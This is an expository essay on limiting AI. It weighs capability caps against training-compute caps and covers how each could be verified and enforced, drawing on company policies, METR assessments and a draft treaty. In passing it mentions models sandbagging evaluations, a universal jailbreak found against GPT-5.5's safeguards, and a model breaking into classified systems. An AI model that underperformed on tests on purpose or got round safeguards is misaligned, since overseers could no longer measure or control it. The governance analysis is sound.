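# Verifying and Enforcing Caps on AI Capability

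## Two ways to state a limit on AI

A limit on artificial intelligence is a rule about how far developers may advance an AI system. Calls for such limits have become common. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Such a limit needs a unit of measurement, and proposals differ on which one to use.

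Some proposals set a *capability cap*, a limit on what an AI system is able to do, regardless of what went into making it. Others set an *input cap*, a limit on the computing power, data or training method used to make it. A capability cap directly limits the abilities people worry about, but it is very hard for inspectors to check. An input cap is easier to check, but it may fail to limit those abilities. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how a model is made.

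### How developers make and run a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". The developer designs a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and runs it through *pretraining*, the first and broadest training stage. The network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of data, and the training program adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The result is a *base model*. Its *log-perplexity*, also known as cross-entropy loss, is its average prediction error per token on text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

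A base model continues text and does little else reliably. *Post-training* turns it into something people can use. *Imitation training* teaches the model to reproduce human examples, without rewarding it for results. *Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards the model for reaching a result, such as a correct proof or working code, however it got there.

After training, a model uses computing power, called *inference compute*, whenever it answers or acts. A user who pays for more of it can have the model reason for longer or try again. The model runs inside a *harness*, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Elicitation* is testers' term for the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and inference compute that bring out what a model can do.

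In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reduces the sequence to two steps, first building a good predictor and then drawing out its latent abilities. A *latent ability* is something a model could do with better elicitation than it has received so far. The idea predates current models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed, among the limits of testing, that models sometimes have capabilities nobody in the research community has noticed.

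The two kinds of cap apply at different points in this sequence. A cap on training compute applies while the developer is still planning the run, and it constrains the later steps only weakly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the gain from post-training at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, at a time when fine-tuning usually used around 1% of the compute that pretraining did. Pachocki's essay favours a cap on log-perplexity as part of a shared standard, which would apply to the base model. Log-perplexity falls between an input and a capability, since it is a result of training but not one that anybody cares about for its own sake. A cap on it would also miss reasoning at the time of use, which, as he concedes, raises capability drastically without changing the perplexity figure. Only a capability cap covers the whole assembled system,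 including the harness, and it can do so only once there is a system to test.

### Caps and triggers

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a clear example of an input cap. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two strong models of 2025, used roughly four and five times that much compute, so the treaty would prohibit training runs like theirs.

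The best-known example of a capability cap is much vaguer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, but gives no number. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "a high-level idea" in a post of 30 November 2026, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A more definite version, invented here for illustration, might prohibit AI systems that can break into more than half of a standard set of protected computer programs.

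Most of the thresholds that governments and companies have adopted are *triggers* rather than either kind of cap. Crossing one starts duties such as testing or reporting, but forbids nothing by itself. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer that does these things may carry on. US Executive Order 14110 set a similar reporting line at 10²⁶ FLOP, until the government rescinded the order. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long essay revised in 2025, complains that the European law "would not directly prevent a dangerous AI system from being developed", which is a fair description of a trigger.

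Triggers can also be defined by capability. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name abilities in their safety policies, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattack, at which they would add safeguards before going further.

Caps and triggers differ in what happens above the line, so one document can contain both. The Scher treaty has a second line at 10²² FLOP, which is a demanding trigger: above it, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring. Pachocki proposes a limit that is harder to classify, which developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A developer facing an ordinary trigger can do the required work and proceed. Under Pachocki's proposal, all developers would have to wait for a scientific advance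 that may take years, and the limit would work as a cap until then.

### Why anyone would stop near the human level

People supervise work by following the steps, redoing part of it, asking a second expert, and reversing the decision if it looks wrong. These methods all depend on a competent person being able to spot the mistake, given time. That is at least plausible when a system thinks no better than its supervisors. OpenAI's statement reflects the same idea, that even if developers succeeded in building perfectly aligned AI, something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

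*Keep the Future Human* makes a sharper version of this point about advice. When a far more capable system recommends a course of action and explains why, the explanation is a useful check only if the person receiving it can tell a good explanation from a bad one. That person may be unable to follow it. Even a clear explanation gives little assurance, because the system could perhaps have made an equally compelling case for the opposite course.

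The argument does not rule out two risks. A system that reasons no better than a person can still work too fast, and in too many copies at once, for its checkers to keep up. And human-level ability in AI research alone might be enough to start a rapid rise in capability past the limit, which is why Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before any system can automate that research. "The human level" is also hard to define when models have a *jagged profile*, far above human ability in some fields and below it in others.

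### Breach is provable, compliance is not

Suppose, all the same, that governments agree on a level. Take a model *m* and a task *t* that testers score from 0 to 1. Let *e* be one particular way of eliciting the ability, that is, one choice of prompt, tools, harness, fine-tuning and inference compute. Write S(*m*, *t*, *e*) for the average score the model reaches under *e*. The model's capability within a budget *B* is the highest score that anyone could reach without spending more than *B*:

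C(*m*, *t*, *B*) = max S(*m*, *t*, *e*), over every *e* with cost(*e*) ≤ *B*

A capability cap at level *c* demands that C(*m*, *t*, *B*) ≤ *c*.

To prove a breach, testers need to find only one method *e* within the budget for which the score reliably exceeds *c*, but to prove compliance they would have to show that no such method exists. If they try a thousand methods and the best score is *s*, they have shown that the capability is at least *s*, but the true capability could still be higher by any amount. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise states that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

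Their example is old, but it shows the size of the problem. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. The Naptime project then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model would have been under the illustrative cap of one half above in the first test and over it in the second, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

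Exhaustive testing is impractical, although it would be conclusive in principle because a fixed budget makes the number of possible methods finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens, and tools and fine-tuning add more methods.

The definition also fails without a budget, because unlimited fine-tuning amounts to training a different and better model. How large the budget should be depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, testers need to consider only what human attackers could draw out of the model. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit, so it is hard to name a budget large enough for that danger.

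Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the asymmetry in terms of probability. Suppose a test procedure has a false-positive rate of ε, meaning that it reports a reproduced success with probability ε when the model lacks the ability. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 1/ε, or 20 if ε is 5%. If the behaviour is rare, a clean result multiplies the odds by roughly 1, however many prompts the testers ran. On Kaur's account, clean results can still be good evidence about how often a fairly common behaviour turns up under a given procedure, but verifying a cap on the best score over every procedure requires different evidence.

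A compute limit, by contrast, applies to a count of the operations performed by all the chips in the run. Each chip's count is its operations per second multiplied by the number of seconds it runs. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so it would take about 5,300 of them to reach the treaty's limit in that week. An auditor with complete records can add up the total and show that it is under the limit as conclusively as that it is over.

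A record of chips is complete only if no unrecorded chips exist, and someone still has to establish that. This is also a negative claim, but it concerns physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is unusually easy to detect and withhold because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, and a few firms dominate key steps in making those chips. Searching for hidden hardware is difficult police work, but states already know how to do work of this kind, whereas nobody has a comparable method for searching all possible prompts.

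### Four tests for any limit

Ease of audit is only one virtue, and a limit could have it and still be useless. Heim and Koessler compare training compute with capability evaluations on a longer list of properties, and four questions drawn from that list apply to any proposed limit:

1. Does it track the danger?
2. Can an outsider measure it?
3. Can a regulator apply it before the model exists?
4. Does it resist gaming?

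Capability tracks danger more closely than compute does. More compute tends to lower prediction error, lower error tends to raise capability, and higher capability tends to raise risk, but Heim and Koessler regard each of these links as imperfect. A limit on capability relies only on the last link, though that link is loose because harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well others defend themselves.

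Compute is easier to measure than capability, and it can be estimated earlier. A cloud provider can verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Checking capability takes access to the model, considerable skill, and perhaps an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the developer. Developers also estimate compute before a training run starts, because large runs are expensive and need planning. They can test capability only during and after training, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of it highly unreliable.

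Developers can get around both compute limits and limits on test scores, but test scores are easier to game. A developer who cuts compute and keeps the same methods gets a weaker model, which is what a compute limit is meant to ensure. With test scores, a company can choose convenient tests, or build a model that does badly on a benchmark but well at the skill it is meant to measure. The model itself may also engage in *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. Compute limits become less effective as better methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute produces. Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress rather than circumvention, which is reasonable for a trigger that officials can revise. The distinction matters less under a fixed cap, because either way developers can train a stronger model without exceeding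 the cap.

They drew up their list with triggers in mind, but a cap has to meet a higher standard. If a harmless model is caught by a trigger, its developer loses some time to paperwork and testing, whereas a cap prevents anyone from having the model. Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute is too crude a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and would use it only as a first filter. Scher and colleagues do use it to make that decision. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and that a limit set too high could do far more harm than one set too low.

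## The case for limiting what a model can do

People who favour capability limits argue that a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous because of that help, however much computing went into it. Koessler and colleagues also trace the risks of advanced AI to what models can do, and point out that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. A rule that limits only the dangerous ability can leave other abilities unrestricted. The Scher treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit a very large model that could only translate, and would permit a small one that was unusually good at breaking into computers. A cap on the ability to break into computers would permit the translation model and prohibit the other.

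Research that makes training more efficient does not weaken a capability cap. If a laboratory learns to train a legal model with a tenth of the compute, the model remains legal. The same discovery would weaken a compute cap, and the regulator would have to lower the limit or restrict the research. A ban on systems that can break into half of a standard set of protected programs applies equally to every training method, provided that someone updates the set as software changes.

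A narrow target also appeals to people who are wary of regulation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that slowing AI is worthwhile. In case slowing becomes necessary, they would specify in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would face pressure to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want any such measure to do little harm if the danger never arrives, and not to put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage.

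### Choosing the ability and the level

All this assumes that somebody has picked the right ability to cap and the right level for the cap. Koessler and colleagues approach that problem through *risk thresholds*, a third kind alongside compute and capability thresholds. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. It might, for instance, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

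Regulators want to prevent harm, so ideally they would base their decisions on estimates of risk. But there have been few AI incidents to base estimates on, and a company that needs a low estimate could easily produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute thresholds only as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures, including fast ones such as pausing. For now, they would use risk thresholds mostly to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

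A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how that last step works. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a group has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each stage once it has passed the one before. Its overall chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the chance at one stage to one in two, the overall chance rises to 5 in 100,000. If it does so at two stages, the overall chance rises to 25 in 100,000. A regulator who will accept an increase of up to 10 in 100,000 would set the capability threshold at the point where a model can give that much help with two stages.

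Nobody can confidently say how large the risks are. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely the harm was. This can make a threshold too strict. A capability limit has the right scope only if the risk estimate behind it is roughly correct.

Their argument also supports only triggers. Justifying a cap takes a further premise, that above some level no available safeguard would be adequate.

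### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

OpenAI comes close to asserting that premise in *People must remain in control of the future*, which, according to A News, Sam Altman wrote with Greg Brockman, the company's president. OpenAI doubts that people could control something vastly beyond their understanding, so it proposes a movable cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities. The cap would rise as those capabilities grew and as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increased.

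There would be a series of capability thresholds below the cap, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the criteria at the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, meaning how reliably people can monitor a model's behaviour, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

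Competition between developers is the reason for wanting common standards. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, that this hurt its competitive position, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If every developer had to stop at the same threshold, a cautious one could wait without falling behind.

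That benefit depends on the others stopping, and OpenAI does not specify a level for the cap, a penalty or an enforcer. It accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, but does not say who would judge whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. It says society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The statement commits OpenAI to the principle of a cap, but a regulator could not apply it to any model.

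### From written definition to verdict

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the relevant capability threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 but still uses capability thresholds.

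One of these thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic defined it in the rewritten policy as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. The two measures can differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal polls that October, employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the past year, the company's models had improved about twice as fast as before.

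Anthropic applied the threshold to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Part of the evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) tested the model for ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It cautioned that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

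In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was still far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic described the outside testing as consistent with that conclusion.

Benchmarks can measure the pace, but it takes time to see whether a rise is sustained. AI's share of the rise depends on how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. METR studied the question for 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI,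 though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this share very uncertain.

If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, a little short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the top, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal. Outsiders cannot easily determine whether the threshold was crossed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

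Anthropic had already acknowledged the problem in February 2026, when it wrote, after deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was now relying on impressions.

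Specialists with extensive access to the same company can also disagree with its verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

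Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast makes sense for a trigger, because safeguards take time to build. But a cap based on a forecast would forbid work because of what someone expected future models to do, and no test could prove a developer wrong if it disagreed.

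Anthropic's verdicts on weapons involve a different sort of judgement. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic could assume the worst about CB-1 without much difficulty, because it already had biological safeguards from earlier models and could deploy Opus 5.5 with them. But it had to decide whether the model had CB-2 capabilities. In tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The company concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. Tests can reveal such weaknesses, but experts have to decide whether they are disqualifying and whether a determined user with a better harness could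 work around them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds by ability, although the 2023 version called them "risk thresholds", as Koessler and colleagues note. The framework covers cyberattacks, an area where ability can be easy to establish. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

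It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for a public release. OpenAI relied on them to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer objected that the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that the model was safe to release. A cap on cyberattack ability would have made the quality of the safeguards irrelevant, but it would also have denied the model to the people who defend networks.

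### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence outright, which would be a capability cap that no safeguards could lift. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion (2026) that no technical solution is in sight that would let people keep control of AI vastly more capable than they are. Miotti adds that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it.

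Miotti describes superintelligent AIs as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous, and able to overpower countries' national security institutions. An inspector would have trouble applying each part of that description. To judge whether a model is "vastly" more capable, the inspector would need a scale and a number. Autonomy depends heavily on the harness and permissions people give a model, so the same model could be legal in one product and illegal in another. Whether a model can overpower a state's security institutions depends on how good those institutions are, and nobody can test this in full without running the risk that the ban is supposed to prevent. Partial success is already hard to classify. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, and an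 inspector would have to decide whether that meets the definition.

The public statement of 2025 defined superintelligence differently, as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In the notation used earlier, C(*m*, *t*, *B*) would have to exceed the best human score by a significant margin for nearly every task *t*. The main practical strength of a capability cap is that one success proves a breach, and this definition removes it. An inspector would need successes across almost the whole range of cognitive tasks, and somebody would first have to list those tasks and decide how many exceptions "essentially" allows. Proving compliance would be no easier, because it would require finding more shortfalls than the definition excuses and showing for each that no method of elicitation could bring the model up to the forbidden level. A model far better than every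 human at cyberattack would also be legal if it was mediocre at a wide enough range of other work.

Miotti's plan for enforcement relies on hardware instead of these measurements. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs the great majority of the leading chips. Large data centres are visible from space, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to reduce the resources needed for superintelligence until this kind of monitoring no longer works, possibly within a few years.

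## The case for limiting training compute

Chips appeal to people who want limits on AI because suppliers can withhold them. Sastry and colleagues contrast them with data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone with a copy can share without losing their own. A government can try to stop a training run by denying the developer access to hardware, even though it cannot retract methods that have already been published.

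Limiting training compute is useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. The link is strongest for prediction error. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to have lower log-perplexity. Compute also helps predict average scores across many tasks, though the correlation is weaker, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A compute limit therefore makes more sense as a response to concerns about general ability than to concerns about one skill, such as designing toxins.

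In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article written mostly at the Institute for Law & AI, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) also argue that a compute limit can restrict the richest developers and leave small companies, universities and individual researchers alone, because training a leading model takes millions of dollars' worth of compute.

However, these writers defend compute thresholds as a trigger for oversight, not as a cap. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter", which should let regulators see what is coming and make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that regulators could lift any that proved unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want a compute threshold to prompt further scrutiny, not to serve as an end in itself. A supporter of a compute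 cap can use their evidence that compute can be measured, but needs a separate argument for forbidding a model because of how much compute it used.

### Counting the operations

There are two ways to do the count. One starts from the design of the model, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. For each token of training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives a simple formula:

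training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it on 8 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under a limit of 10²⁵. There is no reason to think that danger begins between those two models, but any numerical limit will separate some pairs of similar models.

For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. It leaves out some of the computation on long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

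The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the standard 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish the larger of the two example runs in about 35 days and the smaller in about 28.

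People disagree about which operations should count toward the cap. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, and because other companies often fine-tune a finished model many times, which would mean measuring it again each time. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that contributes directly to adjusting the parameters of the deployed model. The choice matters more as post-training grows. Post-training took about 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If the smaller example model had the same split, its 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would be illegal only if post-training counted.

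### Checking a declared run

If the developer declares the smaller run, Erben and colleagues would have it report both counts so that an inspector can compare them. The first count requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, and sometimes details of the model's architecture and the length of the texts. The second requires the number and type of chips, the number format, the duration of the run and records of utilisation. The number format matters because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues would accept averages in place of a log from every chip, because some hardware fails roughly every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

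Electricity use provides another check. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, running 10,000 chips for 28 days should take about 10 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows 12.6 gigawatt-hours, the chips ran for the equivalent of 35 days, long enough for the larger run. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as serving customers on the same chips, but the inspector would know to ask about the extra electricity.

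These comparisons can reveal large misreporting more easily than small. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two counts as evidence of a breach. They note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The two example runs differ by a factor of only 1.25. An inspector who distrusts the utilisation records can get a safe upper bound by assuming that every chip ran at full speed. But 10,000 chips at full speed for 28 days would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this method could not show that the smaller run complied. Chip numbers and time alone would prove compliance only if the run finished in under 12 days. A regulator would therefore have to set the cap below the level it feared, or get better measurements.

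A more serious weakness is that the developer supplies most of this information and could falsify all of it consistently. Cloud companies can supply independent records, because they already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long in order to bill them. Using thousands of chips joined by a fast network for weeks suggests a large training run. These records help less when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same firm, or when a developer splits the work among several providers. A European regulator would also face a legal obstacle, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

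### Looking for undeclared runs

If a developer declares nothing, the inspector has no figures to compare and must first work out who could have carried out a large run. Erben and colleagues propose making cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. For privately owned hardware, regulators could keep a map of large clusters using company announcements, reports of chip sales, satellite images and unusual power use.

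The map has to include fairly small clusters. The rescinded US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. Companies would not have had to report a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, although it could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

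A developer can use a smaller cluster to hide a training run, but the run will take longer. With 1,000 chips, the larger example run would take almost a year, while most leading runs finish within two to four months. That is a long time to keep a run secret, but a government willing to wait might try.

Finding a cluster does not prove that anyone used it for an illegal training run, because the same chips can run models that answer customers' questions. An inspector would also need records of what the chips were used for, and an owner who has hidden a training run has a strong reason to hide those records too. Searches outside the regulator's territory require another government's cooperation or an intelligence service.

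### Evidence that serves both purposes

Inspectors can look for both understated and hidden training runs by testing finished models. From a model's scores, they can estimate its prediction error, and from that the compute normally needed to reach it. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look, as does a strong model from a company that has declared no large run. This method requires no access to trade secrets, but it can only raise suspicion, since the developer may have found a better way to train.

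Employees can also provide evidence, since they may know that a training run took place and how large it was. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation at cloud companies as well as AI developers.

Under the most thorough approach, governments would track every chip from the factory onwards, and chips would log their own activity so that inspectors could regularly check what each chip had done. Erben and colleagues think that a comprehensive system could be highly effective, but the technology was not available when they wrote in 2025, and introducing it would take a concerted effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

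### Compute as a ceiling

Other writers want to prohibit training runs that exceed a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed this in 2023, before the current drafts, with treaty text that borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would make training above a compute limit physically difficult as well as illegal. The paper objects to using capability tests for this purpose because they check for known dangers and can miss unknown ones.

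Their plan has technical, tracking and legal parts, and they expect it to fail if any of these is missing. The technical part would alter the chips, for example to shut down a cluster that exceeds its permitted total compute, or to let only a fixed group of chips work together. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar idea, limiting the connections between chips. A large training run depends on thousands of chips exchanging data quickly, so slow connections would restrict its size even if the owner had plenty of chips. The tracking part would include a world registry of chips and identity checks on buyers. The legal part would restrict exports and production.

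Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the result to a tax system in which employers withhold tax from wages and auditors later look for what withholding missed. A chip that stops at the limit works like withholding, and inspecting its logs works like an audit. They admit that some of these mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready to use.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more specific. Besides the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, it has a separate limit for further training of models that existed before the treaty:

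| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Post-training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

The treaty would limit post-training because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them openly, and nobody can recall the copies. Under the treaty, people could still use these models but not improve them through large-scale further training.

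For a run in the monitored range, the developer would submit the code and an estimate of the compute, and provide supervised access to the data. One American and one Chinese inspector would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body could later request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. This monitoring would also give the authorities some warning if training methods were improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research. The technical body could grant exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. It could permit a very large model that only translated, if the developer requested an exception.

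To make all this enforceable, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, a site would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. Keeping a cluster above that threshold outside a declared site would itself be a breach, so inspectors who found one would not need to establish what it had computed.

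Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 100 would reach the ceiling in less than four months. This ceiling protects better against dangerous models than a limit of 10²⁵ would, but inspectors would have to look for clusters so small that Scher and colleagues expect them to be hard to find. The search would rely on sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, police investigations and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues recognise that these might not be enough if a government set out to undermine the search on its own territory, so the United States and China would also use their intelligence services to watch each other.

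Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls can threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and using these controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their proposed treaty, but they consider an uncontrolled race to superintelligence a greater danger to freedom, because it might leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

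### Why a ban on superintelligence uses a compute number

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what trained systems can do. They chose to limit training compute instead because they want to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing, and nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If a dangerous model did exist, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of others, which would take more invasive measures.

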